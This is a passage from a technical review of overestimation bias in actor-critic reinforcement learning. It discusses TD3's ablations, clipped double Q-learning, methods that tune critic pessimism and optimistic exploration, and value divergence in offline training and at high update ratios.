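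On Hopper, the gains from adding each change separately sum to only 322 points, but adding all three together gains 2,243. No single change has much effect on its own, and removing any one from the full algorithm lowers the score by at least about 900 points.

On HalfCheetah, clipping changes the return by an average of −56, but its effect varies widely with the other parts present. Adding it to the retuned DDPG lowers the return from 8,401 to 6,470. Adding it raises the return by 567 if smoothing is already present and by 1,399 if the delay is present, but lowers it by 260 if both are. Smoothing and delay may make the two critics agree more, which would shrink the penalty from taking the minimum, but Fujimoto and colleagues did not measure the disagreement. Kuznetsov and colleagues also found that HalfCheetah did best without any truncation, which suggests that pessimism helps little on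 this task.

HalfCheetah's fixed episode length does not seem to explain this, even though a uniform bias changes the ranking of policies only when episodes can end early. Fujimoto and colleagues also class Ant as a task with stable episode lengths, and clipping helps more on Ant than on any other task.

#### The two double-estimation variants

The last two rows of the results show variants that replace clipping with the milder remedies Fujimoto and colleagues had rejected. Both variants keep the smoothing, the delay and the retuned settings, so the fair comparison is with TD3 without clipping.

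On Ant, the Double DQN variant raises the return from 850 to 1,092, double Q-learning raises it to 2,446, and clipping raises it to 4,185. We would expect this order if overestimation were limiting the return, since Double DQN reduced overestimation least in the bias measurements and clipping reduced it most. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that Ant benefits greatly from any reduction in overestimation.

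The link between bias and return is weaker on Hopper and Walker2d, where "Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured bias. Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN on both tasks, but it scored lower on Hopper (1,774 against 2,156) and about the same on Walker2d. Only clipping combined low bias with a much higher return. On HalfCheetah, the Double DQN variant has the best score of all eleven versions, 10,307, even though it reduces overestimation the least.

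#### Variation between training runs

Small differences in these results may be due to chance, since runs with different random seeds can end with very different returns. The ablation results don't include standard deviations. For the full algorithm's best average evaluation during training, Fujimoto and colleagues separately report standard deviations of 859 on HalfCheetah, 115 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d and 1,000 on Ant.

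If every version varied as much as the full algorithm, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of SD × √(2/10), or about 384 on HalfCheetah, 51 on Hopper, 241 on Walker2d and 447 on Ant.

By this measure, chance could easily explain HalfCheetah's gains of 260 without clipping and 58 without delay, Walker2d's gain of 130 without delay, and Ant's losses of 30 without smoothing and 431 without delay. The losses from removing clipping on Ant (3,335), Walker2d (1,986) and Hopper (1,467), and from adding only clipping on HalfCheetah (1,931), are far too large to be chance.

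Removing either smoothing or delay lowers Hopper's return by about 900, which also looks too large to be chance. The standard deviation of 115 probably understates the variation, because it describes the best evaluation, and a version that sometimes fails late in training will vary more. But even if the standard deviation were five times as large, a drop of 900 would be about 3.5 standard errors.

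### Higher return as evidence of less exploitation

The ablations show that clipping raises return on three of the four tasks. The reason can't be determined from return alone, because each part of TD3 changes several things at once and return reflects all of them.

Clipping lowers the targets of overrated actions, but it also adds a second critic and steers the actor towards states whose values the critics estimate consistently. Smoothing flattens spurious peaks in the targets and also makes the critic estimate the value of a noisier policy, which may be safer near a fall. Removing the delay makes both the actor and the target networks update twice as often, so either change could explain the drop in performance on Hopper. Fujimoto and colleagues could have separated the two effects by delaying only the actor's updates.

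Retuning alone raised the return on HalfCheetah from 3,163 to 8,401, a larger gain than any of TD3's three changes produced on that task, but lowered it on Hopper from 1,732 to 1,062 and on Ant from 816 to 564. An actor with a higher learning rate exploits the critic's errors faster, so the retuning may have worsened the problem that clipping then corrected. If so, clipping would help less with a slower actor, but the experiments do not vary the actor's learning rate separately.

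To show that return rose because exploitation fell, one would need to run the direct test described earlier on each version, comparing the critic's error at the actor's action with its error at nearby actions. A version whose return rose without a drop in the excess error at the actor's action would have improved for some other reason. Fujimoto and colleagues measured only the average bias.

### Later tests of clipping

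Clipping and ordinary double estimation differ only when the second critic, Q₂, gives a higher estimate than the critic being trained, Q₁. If Q₁ estimates the target action's value at 52.0 and Q₂ estimates it at 48.5, both methods use 48.5. If the estimates are reversed, double estimation uses 52.0 and clipping uses 48.5.

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, tested how much this difference matters. Their method, adaptive distributional double Q-learning, mixes the ordinary Q-learning target with the double one. Like TQC, it trains critics that predict a distribution of returns. Where that distribution is wide compared with those of other actions in the same state, the method gives the critic's own estimate a weight of 0.25 and the other critic's a weight of 0.75. Where it is narrow, the weights are reversed, and in between they are equal. With the estimates above and a wide distribution,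 the target would use 0.25 × 52.0 + 0.75 × 48.5 = 49.4.

One experiment trained four versions of SAC with such critics on five simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The versions used a single estimator, a double estimator, a clipped double estimator and an adaptive mixture. The adaptive version beat the single and double estimators, but the clipped version performed far better than the other three.

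Döring and colleagues had no reason to favor this outcome, which went against their own method. They had expected it, though, because they consider overestimation more severe in these robot tasks than in Atari games, where the adaptive method outscored the single and double estimators. The result agrees with TD3's ablation on Ant, where double Q-learning gained less than half as much as clipping. It seems to matter that clipping never lets the second critic raise the target. But the comparison reports learning curves and the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another. Like TD3's table, it measures returns and doesn't show whether the actor exploited critic errors less.

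*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) removed overestimation control from a different kind of algorithm. An actor needs the critic's slope with respect to the action to be right, but ordinary training only matches the critic's values. The algorithm therefore trains the critic on both the return and the return's slope, which it gets by differentiating through a learned model of the environment. An older method, MAGE, does the same without modelling the randomness of returns.

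Protection against overestimation was still needed even when the slope was trained directly. Debes and Tuytelaars draw ten returns from each of two critics and normally discard the highest five of the 20. When they kept all 20, performance dropped substantially. They also removed MAGE's double estimation and concluded from the two ablations that controlling overestimation is critical for reliable training.

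One reason is that the slope's training target includes the slope of the critic's estimate at the next state, so an error there passes back to the previous state, just as an error in the value does. Debes and Tuytelaars also trained the critic under difficult conditions, with ten updates per environment step and data from a learned model instead of the real environment. An agent with fewer updates and real data might lose less. They present the comparison only in charts of final return and average performance over training.

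Clipping does not always help. *panda-gym* (2021), which introduced simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching, pushing and picking up objects, compares TD3 and SAC with and without clipping. Using a single critic's estimate instead of the minimum either had no effect or improved the results. Clipping also gave no benefit on HalfCheetah, and some later agents can drop it when their critics use layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale.

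### Smoothing and delay on their own

Researchers have tested clipping repeatedly since 2018, but few tests vary only smoothing or only the delay. In one such test, reported in *Estimating Reaction Barriers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pal (2024) added both to SAC, which already takes the minimum of two critics.

Pal's task is a simplified chemistry problem. The agent moves a point across a two-dimensional energy surface from one low-energy valley to another, and tries to keep the energy along the way as low as possible. The reward at each step is the negative of the energy at the new position. Pal varied one addition at a time and recorded the average return over the last 100 training steps:

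| Setting | Return |
|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 8,082 |
| With smoothing | 8,651 |
| Actor updated with every critic update | 4,826 |
| Actor updated every 2 critic updates | 7,738 |
| Every 4 | 7,741 |
| Every 8 | 7,994 |
| Every 16 | 7,677 |
| Every 32 | 5,783 |

Delaying the actor's updates with TD3's setting of 2 raises the return by 60% over no delay. Settings from 2 to 16 give nearly equal returns, and at 32 the return falls sharply. This fits Fujimoto and colleagues' expectation that some delay reduces error while too much leaves the actor with too few updates. But the delay also slows the target networks, as it does in TD3, so the test does not separate the two effects.

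The evidence for smoothing is weaker. The tuned algorithm uses smoothing and a delay of 8, so the rows "With smoothing" and "Every 8" should describe the same configuration. Their returns differ by 657, more than the gain of 569 credited to smoothing. Pal's reported spreads do not resolve this discrepancy because they measure variation over the last 100 training steps, not between runs.

A higher return also does not always mean a better path in this task, because the trained agent tended to hover near its destination, where it could keep collecting reward. The flaw is in how the task defines reward and is separate from errors in the critic.

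Debes and Tuytelaars tested smoothing on its own, without an actor or reinforcement learning. They trained a network to predict a × sin(x), with a drawn at random from 0 to 4, so the best single prediction is 2 sin(x). During training, they added noise to x with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The noise made the network's slope steadier, especially when data were scarce, but introduced a bias that grew with the noise.

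Averaging a sine wave over normally distributed noise multiplies its height by exp(−σ²/2), which determines the size of the bias. At σ = 0.5, both the wave and its steepest slope shrink by about 12%, and at σ = 0.1 by 0.5%. An actor trained on such a critic would receive a gradient that is steadier in direction but slightly smaller. The experiment supports the claim that noise regularises a critic's slope, but it doesn't test whether the steadier slope keeps an actor away from spurious peaks, because nothing in it maximises the function.

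The largest recent study of the delay removes the step that lets errors build up. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran over 33,000 experiments on a task modelled on a real water treatment plant, in which the agent sets the parameters of a pump controller. Among other design choices, they varied how often the actor updates relative to the critic. Schedules that adapt during training, combined with bounded action distributions, stayed reliable across many settings. Common defaults, such as normally distributed actions trained by following the critic's gradient, were among the least reliable.

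The task has no states or future rewards, so the critic learns only from measured rewards, not from its own estimates. The TD errors that TD3's delay is meant to reduce therefore cannot accumulate across states. The actor can still change faster than an inaccurate critic can improve, and the default method's poor reliability is consistent with that. But Shah and colleagues' results do not show how much of TD3's gain from delay comes from giving the critic time to correct its own targets.

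## Varying the pessimism of the critic, and its cost in exploration

Clipping replaces overestimates of action values with underestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this because the actor moves towards overestimated actions but avoids underestimated ones, so underestimates do not spread through the policy update.

Pessimistic algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, without collecting new experience, make a similar trade. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes them as accepting more underestimation errors in return for fewer overestimation errors. An agent trained this way loses little by avoiding an uncertain action, because it could not have tried the action anyway. TD3 gathers its own data, so when it avoids an action, it misses the rewards that could correct its estimate.

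The agent corrects overestimates by trying the overrated actions, but underestimates can persist because the actor avoids the underrated ones. Suppose an actor outputs action A, which is worth 50 and which both critics rate at 50. Action B is worth 60, but the agent has hardly tried it, and the critics rate it at 70 and 45. An actor trained to maximize the lower estimate stays at A, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimates for B. If B were worth only 40 and the critics rated it at 60 and 52, the actor would move to B, the agent would collect poor rewards, and the estimates would fall.

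This example fits SAC, whose actor maximizes the minimum of the two critics. TD3's actor maximizes Q₁ alone, so the penalty falls instead on actions that lead to states where the critics disagree, often unfamiliar ones.

### Pessimistic underexploration

Ciosek and colleagues turned this objection into an argument about the shape of the policy. They treat the minimum as an approximate lower bound on the true value and illustrate the problem with a sketch of a single state, with actions along the horizontal axis. Early in training the policy is broad. The lower bound rises to the left, so the policy moves left and narrows when it reaches the bound's peak. The true value has no peak there, but to discover this the agent would have to try actions well away from the bound's peak, which a narrow policy almost never does. They call this *pessimistic underexploration*.

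A short calculation shows why the policy narrows. Suppose SAC's policy is a normal distribution with spread σ, centred on a peak where the critic's estimate is −c·a². The average estimate over the policy's actions is then −cσ², so a wider spread always costs something. SAC's entropy bonus pushes the other way by adding α log σ, plus a constant. The sum is largest at

σ = √(α / 2c).

With α = 0.02, a gentle peak (c = 1) gives a spread of 0.1 and a sharp one (c = 25) gives 0.02. The agent explores least where the estimated peak is sharpest, whether or not the peak is real. Without the bonus, the best spread is zero. Ciosek and colleagues show the spread shrinking towards zero in a simulation with the critic −a².

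TD3's exploration noise stays at 0.1 throughout training, so its policy cannot narrow in this way. The actor can still settle on a spurious peak, but the agent keeps trying nearby actions.

Ciosek and colleagues describe another way both algorithms waste samples. With normally distributed noise, they sample actions equally often on either side of the policy's mean. Because the policy moves gradually, its earlier versions have usually covered the side it came from, so new samples there add little information.

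Their evidence that underexploration occurs in practice comes from SAC on Ant. They picked six random states from several training runs and plotted the lower bound along a line from the policy's mean in a random direction. In one of the six, a very narrow policy sits on a local peak of the bound. This evidence is weak because the plots do not include true values, so the peak may be real, in which case the policy was right to narrow. A single line through Ant's eight-dimensional action space also shows little of the critic's surface.

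### Exploring with an upper bound

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), the algorithm that Ciosek and colleagues built on SAC, uses different estimates for training and for gathering data. The critics still train on the minimum, and the actor still climbs a lower bound. To decide which actions to try, the agent uses an upper bound:

upper bound = average of the critics + β_UB × half the gap between them.

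At β_UB = 1, the upper bound is the higher of the two estimates. In the example above, action B would have an upper bound of 70 and action A 50, so B would look worth trying.

At each time step, the agent computes the slope of the upper bound at the policy's mean and shifts the mean in that direction before drawing an action. A limit δ on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, sets the size of the shift. For an action with one component, the shift is √(2δ) times the policy's standard deviation. The agent discards the shifted policy after each step, so the upper bound can affect the critics only through the transitions stored in the replay buffer.

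Under this formula, the critics' disagreement affects only the direction of the shift, not its size. If they agreed perfectly, the agent would still shift by the full amount, up the slope of their common estimate.

Ciosek and colleagues tuned the settings by automated search on Ant, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one training run per setting, scored by average return over the first 250,000 steps. The highest-scoring settings for exploration were β_UB = 4.66 and a shift of 6.86 times the policy's spread. For training the actor, the highest-scoring pessimism level was 3.65, whereas taking the minimum of the two critics corresponds to a level of 1. The tuned algorithm was therefore much more pessimistic than TD3 when it trained the actor and much more optimistic when it explored. However, the search covered only pessimism levels of 1 or more, so it could not have shown whether less pessimism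 worked better.

The gains were largest on Humanoid, which was not used for tuning. With four training steps per iteration, OAC finished at 5,033 ± 147 and SAC at 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals), a gain of about 10% with no overlap between the intervals. The comparison is not exact, because OAC's target networks moved at a slightly different rate. On the other tasks, OAC improved somewhat on Ant, did very well on Hopper and matched SAC on Walker2d, while results on HalfCheetah varied too much between runs to compare the two.

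Another version of OAC used the lower bound instead of the upper bound when shifting the policy. The agent still explored away from its mean, but towards actions that the pessimistic estimate favoured. This version did worse than standard OAC on Humanoid and about the same or slightly worse elsewhere. The two versions differ only in the data they collect, so on Humanoid optimistic exploration helped without any change to the pessimism of the training targets.

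### The minimum as one setting among many

OAC leaves the critics' targets at a pessimism level of 1. Other researchers vary the level itself. In the weighted method of He and Hou, WD3, the target uses

η × minimum + (1 − η) × average.

This equals the average minus η times half the gap between the two estimates, so η, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the level of pessimism. With estimates of 52.0 and 48.5, η = 0.5 gives about 49.4, midway between the minimum of 48.5 and the average of 50.25. Triplet-Average Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TADD), also from 2020, likewise weighs a minimum against the average of several critics. Both methods fix the weight before training.

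In *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues trained WD3 with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on several simulated robots. The best weight differed sharply between robots, and none of the five worked well on all of them.

Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same dependence by comparing an optimistic and a pessimistic version of one algorithm, with ten runs each. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. Similarly, in TD3's ablations, clipping helped on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

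Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) changes the level of pessimism during training. It treats the choice of level as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which is like choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each level is a machine, and its payout is the recent improvement in the agent's return. The chosen level applies to both the critics' targets and the actor's objective, whereas OAC's optimism affects neither.

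TOP judges each level by return, which is what the user ultimately wants, so it needs no estimate of the critics' bias. The drawback is that return responds to a new level with a delay. The targets change at once, but many critic updates pass before the change works back through the value estimates and reaches the actor. The return of the next few episodes therefore partly reflects the levels used before.

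In *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) extended SAC with one parameter for the critic's pessimism and another for the actor's. They also found that the best degree of pessimism depends on the task, and they claim an advantage over leading algorithms only when the two parameters are suitably configured.

Testing five pessimism weights on a new task takes five full training runs, so the search may use more experience than a better setting saves. On a physical robot, the search may be impossible. These are the practical reasons to use methods that set the level of pessimism during a single run.

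### Setting the level from measured bias

Three methods from 2021 raise pessimism when the critics seem to overestimate and lower it when they seem to underestimate. They differ mainly in how they measure the bias.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the pessimism using the critics' ordinary training errors. Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), subtracts a penalty from the critics' average estimate. The penalty is a learned number times the average distance between the critics' estimates, and with two critics, a value of 0.5 for that number reproduces the minimum. They assume that the critics' estimates for stored actions are roughly unbiased, because the actor did not choose those actions to maximize the current critics' estimates. If the training targets are on average higher than these estimates, they attribute the excess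 to the actor's exploitation of critic errors, and GPL increases the penalty.

Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and the formula for accumulated bias shows how. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1, so every action is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. The critic rates stored actions at 109.9 and the actor's own action at 110. The target for a stored action is 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9, which matches the critic's prediction. The measured bias is therefore zero, although every estimate is about 10 too high. GPL can detect a bias while it is growing but not after it has settled.

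Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing the estimates with returns the agent actually received. In the version of their method (ACC) for TD3, critic k trains on

yₖ = r + γ [ w Qₖ′ + (1 − w) min(Q₁′, Q₂′) ].

After each update interval, ACC raises w if recent returns were higher than the critics predicted and lowers it if they were lower. The target is the same as TD3's at w = 0, and at w = 1 each critic learns from its own estimate, as in DDPG. With estimates of 52.0 and 48.5 and w = 0.5, the targets use 50.25 for Q₁ and 48.5 for Q₂. Their average is 49.4, the same as WD3's at η = 0.5, so the average pessimism level is 1 − w. But the critics train on different targets, which helps keep them from becoming too similar.

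The return of one episode is noisy, so ACC averages over roughly 5,000 recent state-action pairs and adjusts w in small steps. The noise therefore never enters a training target directly.

Kuznetsov and colleagues chose a method between these two, adding up the actual rewards over the next 500 steps and using the critic's estimate only for the rewards after that. In the example above, where the critic rates the actor's action at 110, this sum is 100.1, so the measured bias is 9.9, compared with a true bias of 10. They then move the control parameter up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the bias. When they tested shorter horizons, a single step, which they consider equivalent to GPL's rule, failed to control the bias and clearly lowered the return. Longer horizons all performed about equally.

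| Method | What the critic's estimate is compared with | How the pessimism changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPL (Cetin and Celiktutan) | one reward plus the penalised estimate at the next state | in proportion to the average difference |
| ACC (Dorka and colleagues) | the discounted return of recent episodes | in proportion to the average difference |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | up to 500 rewards plus the discounted estimate after them | by a fixed step, according to the sign |

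All three groups report good returns. GPL added to SAC, with more critics and many updates per step, scored more than 5,000 on Humanoid within 100,000 time steps. Cetin and Celiktutan report that this was more than nine times as fast as ordinary SAC and 2.5 times as fast as REDQ. The comparison with REDQ is fairer, because REDQ also uses many critics and updates.

Dorka and colleagues applied ACC to TQC, where it adjusts the number of dropped atoms, and compared it with TQC at three fixed settings on six simulated robots. ACC matched the best fixed setting on each robot. Dropping no atoms was much worse on three robots and unstable on Ant, dropping two per critic was clearly worse on two, and dropping five was competitive on only two. ACC also had a smaller value error, which they measured as the absolute difference between estimate and return so that positive and negative errors could not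 cancel.

Kuznetsov and colleagues found that matching a single run of TQC with automatic control would require trying about two fixed settings on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three on Hopper, four on Humanoid and more than six on Ant.

The groups disagree about how predictable the right setting is. In ten runs of each of two SAC variants, Cetin and Celiktutan saw the bias vary between tasks, training stages and even random seeds, and they concluded that no fixed penalty can work. Dorka and colleagues tracked the setting that corrects the bias rather than the bias itself. In their runs, the number of dropped atoms followed a similar path each time on the same robot and differed mostly between robots. If this pattern holds more widely, a schedule learned once for a robot might work for later runs.

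### Zero bias and the best return

All three methods aim for an average bias of zero, which is worthwhile only if the best agents have unbiased critics. Kuznetsov and colleagues found two cases where they do not. On Walker2d, adjusting WD3's weight automatically brought the measured bias closer to zero than fixing the weight at 0.5, 0.75 or 1, but all three fixed weights gave considerably higher returns. The automatic method had moved the weight away from the values that worked best. In the video game Pixelcopter, they varied the number of critics in the minimum, and larger biases again coincided with higher scores.

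They attribute this to using one setting for all states, which can bring the average error to zero while some states still have large positive errors and others large negative ones. They suggest letting the setting vary by state, but concede that correcting the bias in each state may be as hard as learning the value function itself.

A set of measurements from November 2025 makes the relation between bias and return easier to see. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, started from an algorithm called TDDR, which has two actors and two critics. For each training target, TDDR takes the clipped estimate of each actor's next action. It then keeps the estimate that gives the smaller TD error, on the reasoning that this actor is the more stable one. Chen and colleagues blend the estimate it keeps, with weight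 v, with another estimate, with weight 1 − v. The three variants differ in that other estimate:

- DADC uses the clipped estimate of the other actor's action.
- DASC uses Q₁'s estimate of the other actor's action, without clipping.
- SASC uses Q₁'s estimate of the same actor's action, without clipping.

Lowering v moved the critics from underestimation towards overestimation in every variant. Chen and colleagues chose v separately for each task, and DADC did best with v at 0.3 on Ant, 0 on HalfCheetah, 0.9 on Hopper and 0.4 on Walker2d. DASC also did best at v = 0 on HalfCheetah, a setting that removes clipping from the value in the target.

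Each cell below gives the average bias and then the average return, over five runs and the last ten evaluations of each:

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | TDDR | SASC | DASC | DADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 / 641 | −187 / 3,811 | −235 / 4,129 | −161 / 4,444 | −139 / 5,524 | −155 / 5,779 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 / 9,958 | −238 / 10,105 | −384 / 10,666 | −245 / 11,187 | −47 / 12,137 | −168 / 11,694 |
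| Hopper | +315 / 1,712 | −23 / 3,197 | −35 / 3,631 | −35 / 3,660 | −27 / 3,665 | −33 / 3,691 |
| Walker2d | +391 / 2,063 | −82 / 4,360 | −125 / 4,733 | −64 / 5,046 | −73 / 5,050 | −59 / 5,272 |

DDPG overestimates values on all four tasks, while TD3 underestimates them. A return of 3,811 over a full 1,000-step episode on Ant is about 3.8 per step, or a discounted value of about 380 at γ = 0.99. If the bias is measured in discounted reward, TD3's bias of −187 is roughly half the true value. The same calculation gives about 24% on HalfCheetah, 19% on Walker2d and 7% on Hopper.

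Leaving DDPG aside, the agents with the least biased critics do not consistently earn the highest returns. TDDR underestimates more than TD3 on every task, yet earns a higher return on all of them. On Hopper, TD3 has the smallest bias of all six methods, and only DDPG earns less. The method with the smallest bias earns the highest return on two of the four tasks (DASC on HalfCheetah and DADC on Walker2d). Chen and colleagues cite HalfCheetah as a task where overestimation helps, but they report negative bias for DADC and DASC there. Both methods underestimate less than TD3, which may explain their advantage.

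The table also shows that critics can underestimate even when the target value doesn't take a minimum. On Ant and Walker2d, SASC's best v was 0, so its target used Q₁'s estimate alone, yet its critics still ended 161 and 64 too low. The minimum may have contributed, because it still influenced which actor's action the target used. Target noise may also have contributed, because it makes the critics learn the value of a noisier policy than the one the agent finally runs.

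### Less underestimation or better exploration

Making the critic less pessimistic raises the training targets, which may bring them closer to the true values. It also makes the actor more likely to output actions on which the critics disagree, so the agent collects different data. Because both changes happen together, a higher return alone does not show which one was responsible.

On the Ant task, SASC and DADC ended with almost the same bias, −161 and −155, but SASC scored 4,444 and DADC scored 5,779. The gap is about 3.6 standard errors across five runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that controlling bias is not enough on a task that needs a lot of exploration, and that DADC benefits from using both actors' actions in its targets.

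The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because it did not measure how widely the agents explored. SASC also keeps two actors, so the two variants differ in their training targets, and any difference in exploration is indirect. DADC's target averages estimates for two different actions, which could reduce the effect of a spurious peak at either one, much as target policy smoothing does. On Ant, the best-performing weight for SASC also removed clipping from its target value, while the best one for DADC kept it.

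Cetin and Celiktutan come closer to separating the two effects, in tests where the agent sees only camera images. They replaced the minimum in an existing algorithm, DrQv2, with GPL's learned penalty. In a further version they also made the actor temporarily optimistic. Early in training its penalty was 0.5 lower than the critics' penalty, enough to cancel the minimum's whole penalty, and the difference then shrank steadily to zero. They call this *pessimism annealing*. The average scores over 12 tasks after 1.5 million frames were:

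| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| DrQv2, with the minimum | 545 |
| With GPL's learned penalty | 620 |
| With GPL and pessimism annealing | 640 |

The learned penalty accounts for 75 of the 95 points gained, and the deliberate exploration from annealing accounts for the other 20. At 3 million frames, annealing still added 24 points. But the learned penalty probably changes exploration too, so its 75 points probably include some gain from better exploration. Cetin and Celiktutan think DrQv2 did poorly on some tasks because its critic was too pessimistic and it explored too little, a problem GPL would also reduce.

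OAC's comparison with its lower-bound version is cleaner because only the choice of exploratory actions changed. It shows that exploration can account for a gain, but the gain was clear on only one task, and Ciosek and colleagues did not measure the critics' bias. ACC's smaller value errors are evidence for the other explanation. But an agent that explores better also trains its critics on better data, and better data alone could reduce their errors.

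A better test would train two agents from the same replay buffer. An agent with a pessimism level of 1 would act and fill the buffer, while a less pessimistic agent would learn from it without acting. A second run would swap their roles. If lower pessimism helped only when the less pessimistic agent acted, the benefit would come from the data it collected. Any benefit to that agent when it did not act would have to come from the training targets, though it also could not try the actions it overrated and use the new rewards to correct its estimates.

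## Fixed datasets, many updates per step and layer normalisation

TD3 collects one new transition for every critic update, and this new experience corrects the critics when they overrate an action. The correction weakens when the critics make many updates per new transition, and it disappears when the data are fixed. In both cases, researchers found that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates was not enough.

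### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded transitions without further interaction, for instance because trial and error on a real machine would be dangerous. The training target still needs a value for the actor's next action, but the dataset may contain nothing like that action. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how overestimates for state-action pairs missing from the data compound during training and lead to very poor policies or a collapse of learning.

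A simple example shows how the errors compound. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, so every action is worth 100. The dataset holds one action per state, and the critic's current estimate for that action is Q. The actor prefers a different action, which the critic rates k times as highly, so the target for the stored action is 1 + 0.99 × k × Q. The estimate settles at the correct value of 100 when k = 1, but at 198 when k = 1.005. Once k exceeds about 1.01, the estimate grows without limit, because each round of training multiplies it by more than 1.

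With two critics, the target uses the smaller k. If the two values are 1.05 and 1.02, the estimates still diverge, but more slowly. In this example, the minimum prevents divergence only if at least one critic overrates the unseen action by less than about 1%. Two critics trained on the same data and targets tend to share their errors. In a real network, k would vary between states and change during training, but no new rewards would be collected to bring it down.

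The remedy in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* is to keep the actor's actions close to those in the dataset. Its method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to produce actions likely to appear in the dataset for a given state. BCQ prioritises staying close to the data over its other objectives because value estimates may be arbitrarily poor where the dataset has no matching transitions.

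*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a simpler version, TD3+BC, which changes only TD3's actor update. BC stands for *behaviour cloning*, or training a policy to copy recorded actions. For each stored state s and action a, the actor maximises

λ Q₁(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The second term penalises the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. The weight λ is a constant α divided by the average absolute value of Q₁ over the batch (*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2023).

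Suppose the recorded action is 0, the critic's estimate rises by 20 for each unit of action, the average estimate is 100 and α is 2.5. Then λ is 0.025, and the actor chooses the action a that maximises 0.5a − a², which is 0.25. Without the penalty, it would choose the largest allowed action, 1. If all the critic's estimates became ten times as large, λ would shrink by the same factor and the actor would still choose 0.25, so scaling up the estimates does not weaken the penalty's effect.

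The penalty barely discourages the actor from moving to a narrow spurious peak close to the recorded action. At a distance of 0.05 the penalty is only 0.0025, while a peak of height 10 can add as much as 0.25 to the actor's objective at this λ. TD3+BC relies on the data to correct the critic there.

TD3+BC still trains its critics as TD3 does. *SelfBC* (2024) gives the full target, which includes both the smoothing noise and the minimum. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the minimum and the cloning term as complementary, because the minimum reduces overestimation and the cloning term restricts the actor to actions the data support. TD3+BC matched the leading offline algorithms of its time, which shows that TD3 lacked a constraint on the actor. This result does not show whether the minimum is still necessary with that constraint.

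Tests on Atari games support the link between value errors and poor offline results. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared algorithms on data recorded by a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and a DQN agent trained with fresh experience. The paper also introduced a version of BCQ for discrete actions, which beat all the others. The strongest performers had stable value estimates. This stability may have caused the better scores, but good policies may also be easier to evaluate.

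### Many updates for each new transition

The *update-to-data ratio*, or *replay ratio*, is the number of gradient updates per new time step. TD3 uses a ratio of 1. A higher ratio extracts more learning from each transition, which matters when data are slow to collect, as on robots. But it also means the actor and critics are updated more times before new data can correct the critics' errors.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random samples on Finger-spin, a simple simulated task, and updated a SAC agent 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times on those samples alone before resuming normal training. They call this step *priming*, after an earlier experiment by other researchers. Average Q-values began at a reasonable level and then diverged drastically. The more priming an agent received, the larger its Q-values became and the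 worse it performed afterwards. Agents could recover, but only slowly, because they first had to unlearn the huge values.

The divergence appeared on stored state-action pairs, whose rewards the critics had trained on thousands of times. Ordinary overfitting would produce accurate values on those pairs and errors elsewhere. Values also diverged outside the priming setup, at arbitrary points in training on humanoid-run with 32 updates per time step. The critic's training error rose as they did, so the critics were failing to fit even their own data.

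Hussing and colleagues conjecture that the divergence begins at unseen actions. The critic overrates such an action, the overestimate enters the target for a stored pair, and the resulting large gradient disturbs the whole network. In their account, the optimiser, Adam, then amplifies the disturbance because its updates depend on running averages of past gradients. To test the role of unseen actions, they added a behaviour-cloning penalty to the actor during priming, much as TD3+BC does. The divergence became much smaller but did not disappear, which is good evidence that unseen actions contribute. The evidence for Adam's role is weaker. Its running average of squared gradients grew together with the Q-values, but this could also be a consequence of the divergence.

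SAC takes the minimum of two critics, and its values diverged anyway. Hussing and colleagues treat this as their main evidence that the divergence is an optimisation failure and involves more than maximisation bias. Judging by the small model above, part of the divergence may have a simpler explanation, which is that both critics overrated the same unseen actions.

#### Limiting what a critic can output

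Their remedy changes the critic network. The last layer of a critic multiplies a vector of features x by a vector of weights w to produce the estimate. *Output feature normalisation* (OFN) divides x by its length first:

Q(s, a) = w · x / ‖x‖.

The normalised vector has length 1, so the size of the estimate is at most ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, for any action. In a network without layer normalisation, the features can grow as the action moves away from the data, and the estimate grows with them.

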